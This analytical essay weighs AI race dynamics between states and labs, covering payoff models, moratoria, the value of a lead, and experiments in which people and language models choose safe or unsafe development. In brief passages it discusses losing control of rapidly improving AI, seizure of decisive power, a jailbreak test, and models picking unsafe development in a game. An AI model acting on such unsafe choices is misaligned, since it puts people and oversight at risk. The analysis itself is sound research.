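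The argument assumes that a pause would make ASI safe. If pausing removed only two-thirds of the danger and slowed states just as much, those level in the race would need a *C* of 2.7 instead of 1.6. The argument also assumes that governments consider catastrophe much worse than defeat. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do, citing open letters, new government safety institutes, and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence is weak because much of it concerns how likely people think a catastrophe is, which the model fixes at 15 percent, and because President Trump has since rescinded the Biden executive order that they cite. Advances that make AI more frightening may also make winning seem more valuable.

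The model gives less reason for hope about companies, because a purely commercial lab might lose its whole business whether a rival won or a disaster struck, which would make *C* zero. Such a lab would race unless its lead was overwhelming. A moratorium is in a lab's own interest only if its leaders care about more than the company.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the beliefs people use to justify a race also make it too dangerous to run. They reason from two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments understand this.

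Racing increases the risk of war. If a state thinks its rival's ASI will soon make its own nuclear weapons useless, it has reason to attack the rival's data centers first. If it holds back only because it hasn't noticed the danger, the rival has no need to race against it. It might hold back because it doesn't know how close the rival is, but enormous data centers are hard to hide. If it holds back because it expects to win the race itself, it must be close behind, and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because a follower that can steal the leader's models keeps up, and one that can't has more reason to attack.

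Losing control of the AI also becomes more likely. The advantage is decisive only if the leading country's AI improves faster than others can copy it, and methods of controlling AI are most likely to fail when it improves that fast. Even if the country stays in control, the few people who command its ASI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so a country that raced to protect democracy could lose its own.

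Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too, so inspections need not be perfect.

These payoffs assume that states mainly want to survive. A state that wanted to dominate others might value racing alone at more than 10, which would restore the prisoner's dilemma. Even a state that only wants to survive may race if it distrusts its rival enough. In another example, the United States builds ASI because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI, but a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back.

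*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, strong safety efforts frequently failed near the end because states that were behind started a conflict. The players were acting out their own expectations, so this is weak evidence of what real governments would do. But a follower might start a war even if its fears were unjustified. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could also go to war expecting to win.

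The prize may also be smaller than racers think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a single advance may not be enough to dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. A state might need AI many generations ahead of its rivals', and it would struggle to gain that lead if they could steal its models. They rate the labs' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level can stop the best-resourced state attackers.

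They don't say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* reports that advocates of racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race too.

### How talk of a race might start one

Talking about a race might have the same effect. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about the race narrative as well as the race itself. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes the stronger claim that the narrative could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, and quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh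 calling it a "dangerous fiction." Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how this could happen: one country invests in AI to defend itself, the other sees a threat and invests more, and each round seems to confirm that the race is real.

American talk can start a race with China only if China is not already racing and its leaders respond to what Americans say. Transformer gives some evidence that China is not already racing. China's main AI strategy never mentions AGI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, although its latest five-year plan does mention exploring paths to general AI. There is less evidence that China's leaders respond to American talk. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said that the American plan to win "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

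The effect within the United States is easier to see. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." If such warnings help defeat rules that would bind every American lab, they make the labs race harder against each other, even if they have no effect in China.

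Rhetoric is probably not the main cause, though. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that race talk also reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers. Labs would still compete for those researchers, and for customers, even if nobody talked about a race with China.

### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead.

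Anthropic worries most that powerful AI would let authoritarian governments monitor and repress people without needing people to carry it out. AI may also shift the military balance quickly, because a government could put a new model's hacking or targeting abilities to use within weeks. Anthropic thinks a clear lead would give democracies time to set rules for AI. It also thinks a close race would be bad for safety, because companies would feel more pressure to release models without careful testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

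Anthropic adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model was easier to misuse, but it doesn't show that American labs would be better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

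Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries that met the coalition's standards could join and share the benefits of AI. At home, he also wants the most powerful models to undergo mandatory tests and the government to be able to block dangerous ones.

Much of this plan would widen the lead by slowing China down, through tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). These steps don't require American labs to go faster. If they worked, they could even reduce racing, because American labs could slow down without being overtaken.

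The Manhattan trap still applies to some extent, because a lead becomes more dangerous to pursue as it becomes more valuable. Anthropic says the competition has no finish line, so it does not assume that one breakthrough settles everything. But Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If China's leaders believe that, they have a strong reason to sabotage American AI before the gap gets that wide.

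Arbel and Tokson agree that a lead is worth having but doubt that moving fast can preserve it. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed rivals that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think a lasting lead is more likely to come from chip design, data centers and power generation, which are harder to copy.

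### Whether a lead can be spent on safety

A leader can use its lead to slow down and work on safety, but a small lead doesn't help much. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if both states race. The next table shows what happens if the leader pauses and the follower doesn't, with *σ* still at 0.1.

| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Leader's chance if it pauses alone | Chance of catastrophe if it pauses alone |
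|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 12% |
| 73% | 38% | 9% |
| 88% | 62% | 6% |

A competitor with a large lead can remove more than half the danger and still probably win, while one with no lead gives up most of its chance of winning and removes only a fifth of the danger.

Also, American labs can use a lead over China to slow down only if they do so together. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI or Google could overtake it long before a Chinese lab did. Even if the American labs slowed down together, Gan's best rule with a 12-month limit on delay could use up an entire 12-month lead and still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

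The American lead might last longer than this suggests. Anthropic says Chinese labs stay close partly by copying American models. If so, they would have less to copy when American labs slowed down, and a one-month pause would shorten the lead by less than a month.

Anthropic also claims that talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The moratorium model suggests otherwise, because a follower level with the leader will join a pause if *C* is at least 1.6, while one with only a 12 percent chance of winning will join only if *C* is at least 3.6. A large lead makes it easier for the leader to be careful alone but harder to get the follower to agree.

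Sharing the benefits of AI would help. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the weak follower's threshold falls from 3.6 to 2.2. Amodei's coalition would share benefits with its members, but only if they reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government may refuse to do.

### Careful labs at the frontier

A similar argument applies to companies. A lab that cares about safety can't do much good from far behind, because rivals and governments pay more attention to companies with the best models. It may also need such models for its research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing, but they acknowledge that safety findings from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones, and that advanced AI could do some of the safety research itself.

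Events in September support the point about influence. Amodei's rivals quickly endorsed his call to pace the frontier, and they would probably have given it less attention if it had come from a company with mediocre models.

But a careful lab at the frontier is also another competitor, and in Gan's model each extra lab makes the others race harder. A careful lab therefore has to do enough good to make up for speeding up the others.

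A lab's leaders are poorly placed to judge whether the trade is worthwhile. If Cowen is right, the heads of several labs each believe that their own company is the one the world should trust. At most a few of them can be right, but by this argument all of them should keep racing. The argument is convincing only for a lab that would give up its position if its own tests showed that continuing was too dangerous.

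### Competition and the protection of incumbents

Some people think competition in AI is good and don't want it slowed. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group, regards AI as part of a global digital economy in which American and Chinese companies depend on each other and customers choose from both. It thinks competition and open markets benefit every society, and calls it incoherent to deny China advanced chips while asking for China's help in controlling the pace of AI worldwide.

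The two policies conflict, but a government could use chip controls as leverage for an agreement, just as the United States and the Soviet Union built weapons while negotiating limits on them. A bigger problem with the case for competition is that labs ignore the danger they create for others. Faster progress is mostly a benefit if that danger is small, but if it is large, every lab has too little market incentive to slow down.

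Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz opposes safety regulation and supports a national race. According to Transformer, he wrote in an essay against such regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance. His firm invests in startups, which have a particular reason to fear rules that favor established companies. Sacks raised a similar concern when he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.

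Whether a slowdown protects incumbents depends on how the rule is designed. Suppose every new model had to undergo safety tests costing $20 million. The tests would take a fifth of the budget of a startup that spends $100 million a year, but only 0.1% of the budget of a lab that spends $20 billion. Amodei's proposal avoids much of this disparity by testing only models above a threshold of computing power, though a well-funded challenger would still have to pay for the tests.

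A limit on how fast the frontier advances has nearly the opposite effect. A lab six months behind could continue at full speed until it caught up, while the leader had to wait. The leader would lose its advantage, so seeking such a limit would be strange if it only wanted protection from rivals. The charge is more plausible when the leading labs negotiate the terms among themselves, because they could write rules that keep challengers out or use the talks to agree on prices.

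## How much arriving first is worth

Gan assumed that the prize made up half of the industry's value, but nobody knows its real size, partly because a lab could win two different things by arriving first. The commercial prize is the extra profit from having a better model than its rivals. The strategic prize is lasting power over those rivals, which a lab might gain if its AI became good enough at AI research to keep it ahead permanently. Sales and prices provide a lot of evidence about the commercial prize but very little about the strategic one.

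### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. The index combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held the lead for about seven weeks.

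These figures overstate the turnover somewhat, because some of the differences are smaller than the measurement error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.4 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out 23 days later and scores 153.8, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than nine points wide. However, a lab that withholds its best model may be further ahead than its public models suggest.

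Users only slightly prefer one leading company's model to another's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Under the standard formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only about 53 percent of the time.

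### What a lead earns

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's, according to 腾讯科技's *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, a Chinese commentary on the September debate about slowing down. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Ramp, an expense software company, tracks which AI companies its American business customers pay, and its figures show a similar reversal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
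|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying, January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| Businesses paying, April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| Businesses paying, August 2026 | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| Revenue, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |

The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), which puts Google at 4.5 percent. The April figures come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), and the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. The revenue figures overstate Anthropic's lead because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains.

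A better product can win customers quickly. But the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose 15 percentage points between January and April, while the share paying OpenAI fell by less than four, so most of Anthropic's gain was not matched by a loss at OpenAI. At least 8.6 percent of Ramp's customers paid both companies in January, because the two shares add up to 8.6 points more than the 46.8 percent that paid for any AI.

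Falling behind did not do OpenAI permanent harm either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits its recovery to competitive new models, price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents. In the third quarter, both companies' revenue grew by nearly half, and OpenAI's share of their combined revenue hardly changed.

Growth this fast is a reason to hurry even without a prize for arriving first. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a quarter and its revenue grows by 50 percent a quarter. If a late release holds revenue flat for one quarter before growth resumes, the lab will earn a third less in every later quarter than it would have earned on time, for as long as the growth lasts. Some of that loss would occur even if every rival were equally late, so part of the lab's reason to hurry doesn't depend on beating them.

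### Prices, open models and distillation

A lab soon has to lower the price of whatever it sells. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls. Cottier and colleagues found that it falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. Erol and colleagues found that the cost of getting a correct answer to mathematics problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one test and 3.2-fold a year on another. If the price falls tenfold a year, work that costs $10 today will cost about $5.60 in three months and $1 in a year.

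Labs even undercut their own models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026. On September 30 it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on a test of complex software engineering at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026).

Falling prices don't hurt a lab if its customers buy enough extra. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens, the units of text that models process, fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 about six months later. At that price, customers would have to use 69 percent more tokens to spend as much as before. They are using many more, but Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, doubts that the increase will keep making up for the price cuts, because much of it goes to cheaper models. The most advanced models handled 45 percent of tokens, down from a peak of 53 percent in August.

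Open-weight models limit what a lab can charge for older capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that they trailed the best closed models by three months in October 2025, by four months in May 2026, and, for hacking skills alone, by six to seven months in October 2026. These estimates measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as open ones are now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that this differs from how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. A developer that is four months behind and progresses at half the leader's speed will need eight months to get there, and a lab should use the eight-month figure when deciding how much its lead is worth.

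The size of a lead also depends on what a model is used for. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on key benchmarks, as Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports. But Epoch's October estimate of China's lag in hacking is still within Amodei's range, so the model's success on general benchmarks did not prove him wrong.

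So far, few American businesses have switched to open models, although an executive at Mozilla told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. Ramp estimates that at most 3.6 percent of its customers use open models, and its *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* finds no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A lead of a few months may be worth less than this gap suggests, because Chinese firms also have far fewer chips to serve customers with, and many American companies might avoid Chinese suppliers even if their models were better.

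Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, helps a follower catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether it can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. One test used the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 to train smaller models. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters (the numbers a model uses to process each token) solved 72.6 percent, and one with about a twenty-fifth as many solved 28.9 percent. Epoch roughly guesses that distillation is equivalent to giving a follower several times as much compute, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it.

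A follower can't use distillation to surpass the model it copies, and it can't start until that model is available. A lab that holds back its best model is therefore harder to copy, but it gives up the revenue that model would have earned.

On this evidence, each lead is worth a good deal while it lasts, but it doesn't last long. Labs still have reason to keep racing, because one that stops improving will soon be selling something its rivals offer for much less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* similarly concludes that short leads put pressure on companies to keep developing better models, though companies can also compete on other services. Labs can therefore race hard even when the prize for each lead is small, if they have to win it repeatedly.

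### Pioneers in other industries

Research on consumer products also suggests that being first is worth less than people think. Early studies found that pioneers, the first firms to sell a new kind of product, kept large market shares for a long time. But Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, pointed out that these studies relied on a few databases that left out failed firms, and on one person's account of each company's history. Suppose five of ten pioneers fail and the other five each hold 20 percent of their markets. The pioneers in a database of survivors would have an average share of 20 percent, but the average for all ten is 10 percent. Someone at a successful company may also wrongly remember it as the first.

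Golder and Tellis instead used records from when each market began. They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers failed. The firms that became early market leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers, on average.

Defenders of pioneer advantage reply that this failure rate means little unless later entrants fail less often. Advantages that raise a pioneer's market share should also help it survive. The 13-year figure needs a similar comparison. With about ten brands in each category, pioneers would lead only about one category in ten if order of entry made no difference. Pioneers could therefore fail to lead most markets and still have an advantage over any particular follower.

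The effect of entry order also varies by product. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* finds that pioneers do better where customers want variety and worse where customers care most about quality. Pioneers also have lower market shares and fail more often where later entrants get better technology. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998), in *Late Mover Advantage*, give the example of Gillette, which overtook Star, an earlier razor company, by continuing to innovate.

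AI looks like a bad market for pioneers, because customers care about quality and each new generation of chips lets a latecomer train a better model for less. But a pioneering AI lab can retrain its models on new chips too, so it is less likely than a manufacturer to get stuck with old technology. The history of products like razors is also no guide to a product that might improve itself.

### How a lead of months might become decisive

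The argument for a strategic prize starts from AI that can do AI research:

1. One lab builds AI that can do most of its research a few months before its rivals do.
2. It runs many copies, so its research speeds up while its rivals still rely on people and weaker AI.
3. The research produces better AI, which speeds up the research again.
4. Before its rivals can catch up, the lab or its government uses the better AI to gain money, chips or military power that they can't match.

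Anthropic emphasizes this argument about the United States and China. More compute lets a lab run more experiments, which leads to better algorithms, and Anthropic expects the lead to compound as models help to build their successors. It also expects advanced AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI and wants the government to protect America's lead. But Epoch, which has no such interest, also thinks that labs able to run more of the best AI could pull away, even if their advantage in compute didn't grow. In April 2026, it judged the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing."

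How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At that rate, a lab with a three-month lead is about 0.83 doublings ahead, so its models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long. If the leader's model can do a 40-hour task, the follower's can do one of about 22 hours. This advantage is useful but not decisive, and the ratio stays the same if both labs keep improving at the same rate.

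The leader's advantage grows if AI speeds up the leader's research. The next table shows how much longer the leader's tasks are than the follower's six months after the leader's research speeds up. In the middle column, the follower gets the same speedup three months after the leader, when it reaches the level at which the leader got it. In the last column, the follower never gets the speedup.

| Speedup from automated research | Follower speeds up too | Follower never speeds up |
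|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Twice as fast | 3.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | About 320 times | About 58,000 times |

In the middle column the follower is always three months behind, but those three months are a larger lead when progress is faster. At double speed, the leader is still probably not far enough ahead to dominate anyone. At ten times the speed, it gains more than two years' worth of today's progress in those three months. A decisive lead therefore requires either a very large speedup or a follower that can't do what the leader did.

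Even the large numbers in the table don't directly measure power. A model that can do a task 320 times as long is not 320 times as powerful, and some of what a lab would need for dominance, such as factories and weapons, takes time to build no matter how good its software is.

The November finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier is closest to the second row. Its rivals have similar tools and are presumably speeding up too.

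### Why the lead might not grow

A tenfold speedup may be hard to achieve because AI researchers, human or artificial, have to wait for experiments to run. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI does everything else instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. For it to go ten times as fast, experiments can take up at most a tenth of the original time. Epoch reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes on experiments, which suggests that this limit is important. Better AI might get around it by choosing experiments more wisely and so running fewer of them.

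If computing power is the bottleneck, the strategic prize goes to whoever has the most chips, and arriving first matters less. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues this in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He says countries can copy models and steal their weights, so their long-run position depends on how much AI they can run. He estimates that the rest of the world has 10 or 12 times as much compute as China, while China's lag in models has shrunk from 18 months to about six since ChatGPT came out. The compute gap is a reason to expect a lasting American lead over China, but it gives much less reason to expect a lasting lead for OpenAI over Anthropic, or the reverse, since both can buy enormous quantities of chips.

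Followers can also learn from what the leader has done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek was among the labs that released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Researchers who change jobs also bring knowledge with them.

Epoch doubts that this is enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. Leaders also learn from followers, and even a follower that knew exactly what to do might need three months for a new training run. At the rate of progress METR estimates, the leader's models would by then handle tasks 1.8 times as long.

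A lab with automated researchers could also make itself harder to imitate by keeping its best models secret, but it would lose sales that help pay for its chips. Unless investors or a government made up the difference, it would have less money for the compute its lead depends on. So it may have to give up some of the commercial prize to pursue the strategic one.

The fourth step of the argument, in which a better model becomes lasting power, has the least evidence. Leads between American labs have lasted weeks or months, and no lab has yet turned one into anything permanent. Under the argument, a lead becomes decisive only once AI does most of the research, so this record doesn't refute it, but a lab racing for the strategic prize is relying on a forecast.

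### Why labs and investors may overestimate the prize

People remember pioneers that succeeded and forget those that failed, and the databases that Golder and Tellis criticized have a similar bias. In a MarketingProfs article about their later study of 66 markets, Tellis and Golder say that most pioneers fail and that companies often rush out flawed products because they believe in being first. An AI company that overestimates the value of being first might make the same mistake with a more dangerous product.

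The people who run frontier labs may also overestimate the prize because of how they were selected. Suppose a hundred people estimate the prize, and their guesses are right on average but vary widely. Those who guess highest are the most likely to start a lab or fund one, so the people in the race will tend to overestimate the prize even though the hundred as a group do not. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse.

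A lab can also mistake the growth of the whole market for a reward for winning, and credit its latest model for the extra revenue. Revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by nearly half in the third quarter of 2026, and at most one of them could have been ahead.

Valuations offer only a rough check on these beliefs. In November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares. OpenAI had less revenue but was worth about 89 percent as much as Anthropic, so investors evidently did not think that second place in sales was a disaster. Each valuation already includes some chance of winning the prize, so the $150 billion difference between them does not measure the prize itself. The difference would imply a prize of $1.5 trillion if investors thought Anthropic was 10 percentage points more likely to win, but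 only $300 billion if they thought it was 50 points more likely. Schneider's offhand guess was that coming second instead of first might cost $250 billion in market value.

Labs could also be underestimating the strategic prize, since no share price would capture the value of controlling the world's most powerful technology. There is much less evidence that could correct an overestimate or underestimate of this prize.

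### How spending commitments make second place worse

According to 腾讯科技, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had promised to spend up to $600 billion on renting servers over five years. That averages up to $120 billion a year, more than twice its annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, close to 60 percent of its revenue.

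Fixed commitments like these can make a company's survival depend on winning a modest commercial prize. Suppose a lab will earn $150 billion in revenue next year if it comes first and $110 billion if it comes second. If it can buy compute as needed, at a cost of 70 percent of revenue, its profit is $45 billion in first place and $33 billion in second. If it has already committed to spending $120 billion on compute, it makes a profit of $30 billion in first place but loses $10 billion in second. The commitment raises the cost of coming second from $12 billion to $40 billion, even though customers value the better model no more than before.

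In Gan's model, this lowers *B*, the value every surviving lab keeps, and so raises the prize's share of the total. A lab's leaders might then race harder because of a contract they signed when they were more optimistic.

The commitments also make further research look cheap. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. A lab has to pay for the chips it has contracted for whether or not it uses them, so if sales disappoint, it can use the spare chips for capability research at little extra cost. It could also use them for safety research or rent them out, but a lab short of customers will probably want a better model first.

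A lab might survive a short delay even if it loses customers. 腾讯科技 argues that market share would shift quickly if one company delayed a release by three months for safety tests while a rival released its next model. The figures from January to April support this, but OpenAI's recovery suggests that a company can win customers back. The delay is most dangerous for a lab that needs to raise money during those three months, because investors may not wait for it to recover.

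### Observations that would settle the question

The size of the commercial prize should become clearer as labs overtake each other. The strategic prize is harder to measure, because most of the evidence will be inside the labs.

| Observation | If arriving first is worth little | If it is worth a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of a lab that loses its lead | They move their spending within months | They stay |
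| Price of a new capability | It collapses once a rival matches it | It holds up |
| Time the best model stays ahead | It remains weeks or a few months | It lengthens as AI does more research |
| A follower that reaches the leader's earlier level | It speeds up as the leader did | It falls further behind |
| A lab with better AI but fewer chips | A lab with more chips overtakes it | It stays ahead |

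The first two rows concern the commercial prize, and so far they suggest it is small for business customers. It may be larger in OpenAI's consumer business. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, long after GPT-4 lost its lead. If those users stay through several more changes of leader, being early was worth a lot in the consumer market.

The other rows concern the strategic prize. The fourth row is the most informative, because the table of speedups shows how much depends on whether a follower can repeat what the leader did. To check it, outsiders would need to know when each lab's internal models reached the same score on the same test. If two labs reached one level three months apart and the next level six months apart, the leader would be pulling away. If the second gap were three months or less, automated research would be speeding up both labs without widening the lead.

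## How developers react to rivals' progress and announced dates

How labs respond when they learn they are behind partly determines whether the leader pulls away. They rarely explain these decisions in public, so some researchers have studied people playing a simplified race instead.

### People in a simplified race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and had pairs of them run rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a company forward one step. An unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

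The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points but may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a winner that chose unsafe development in half the rounds would have a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

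Players chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would act more safely at 90 percent. They had also expected players' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but a separate test of players' taste for gambles didn't predict what they did in the race.

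This is a problem for models of the race as well as for the two predictions. In one version of the researchers' model, where players tend to copy whichever strategy earns the highest payoff, 98 percent of choices are unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 2 percent are when it is 90 percent. The model fits what people did only if payoffs have very little influence on which strategies spread. Lab leaders may respond to danger more than the online volunteers did, because they have more time to think and far more at stake.

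Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Players tended to follow their rivals. Among players who had chosen safe development in the last round, the odds of an unsafe choice now were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe development, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, which would produce much the same pattern. In another regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the multiplier falls to about 1.3 and could be due to chance.

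The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The next table uses the paper's fullest regression to compare a player one step behind with a player who is level.

| Choices in the last round | Odds of an unsafe choice when one step behind, relative to being level |
|---|---|
| Both safe | 1.34 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 1.08 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 0.84 |
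| Both unsafe | 0.81 |

Players who were behind took more risk mainly when both players had just made safe choices. That result is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out each player's first choice. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, slightly safer when behind.

Players who fall behind in this game may also take more risk simply because they understand the rules, under which only the winner can suffer a setback. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one more unsafe round raises the winner's chance of losing more than 100 points by ten percentage points. For a player who is sure to lose, that round adds 1.4 points at no risk. In an AI race, a disaster could ruin the laggard too, so the experiment can't show how labs would behave when they share the danger.

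### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 percent for Google's models.

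GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent, but nothing predicted its choices well, whereas a rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did. The size of the lead mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Google models. Only Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to the rival's last move, as people did, and it made much safer choices than they did.

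The models' reactions to falling behind also depended on how the researchers described the companies' executives. In races among three to five copies of GPT-5-nano, players in last place chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time and leaders 20 percent. When the researchers described the executives as keen on risk, leaders chose it more often than players in last place, 63 percent of the time compared with 50 percent.

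Some of these choices may reflect mistakes about how the game works. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may do better. Still, races between language models are poor evidence of how lab leaders would act, because the results depend heavily on which model is playing and how the researchers describe its role.

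### When one lab's move is a reaction to another's

Labs release models so often that almost every announcement comes shortly after a rival's. Ding suggests checking whether a lab had already planned its supposed reaction, and separating attempts to build more capable models from defensive measures. Many apparent reactions were either already planned or defensive.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google declared a "code red" because its leaders feared for the future of Google Search, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

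It is harder to tell how much earlier Bard came out as a result. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that in a different world the company would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line." Bard came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so Google may not have moved the date by much. Pichai said Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" when ChatGPT came out. Google evidently had not fixed them all by February, when Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error about a space telescope and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

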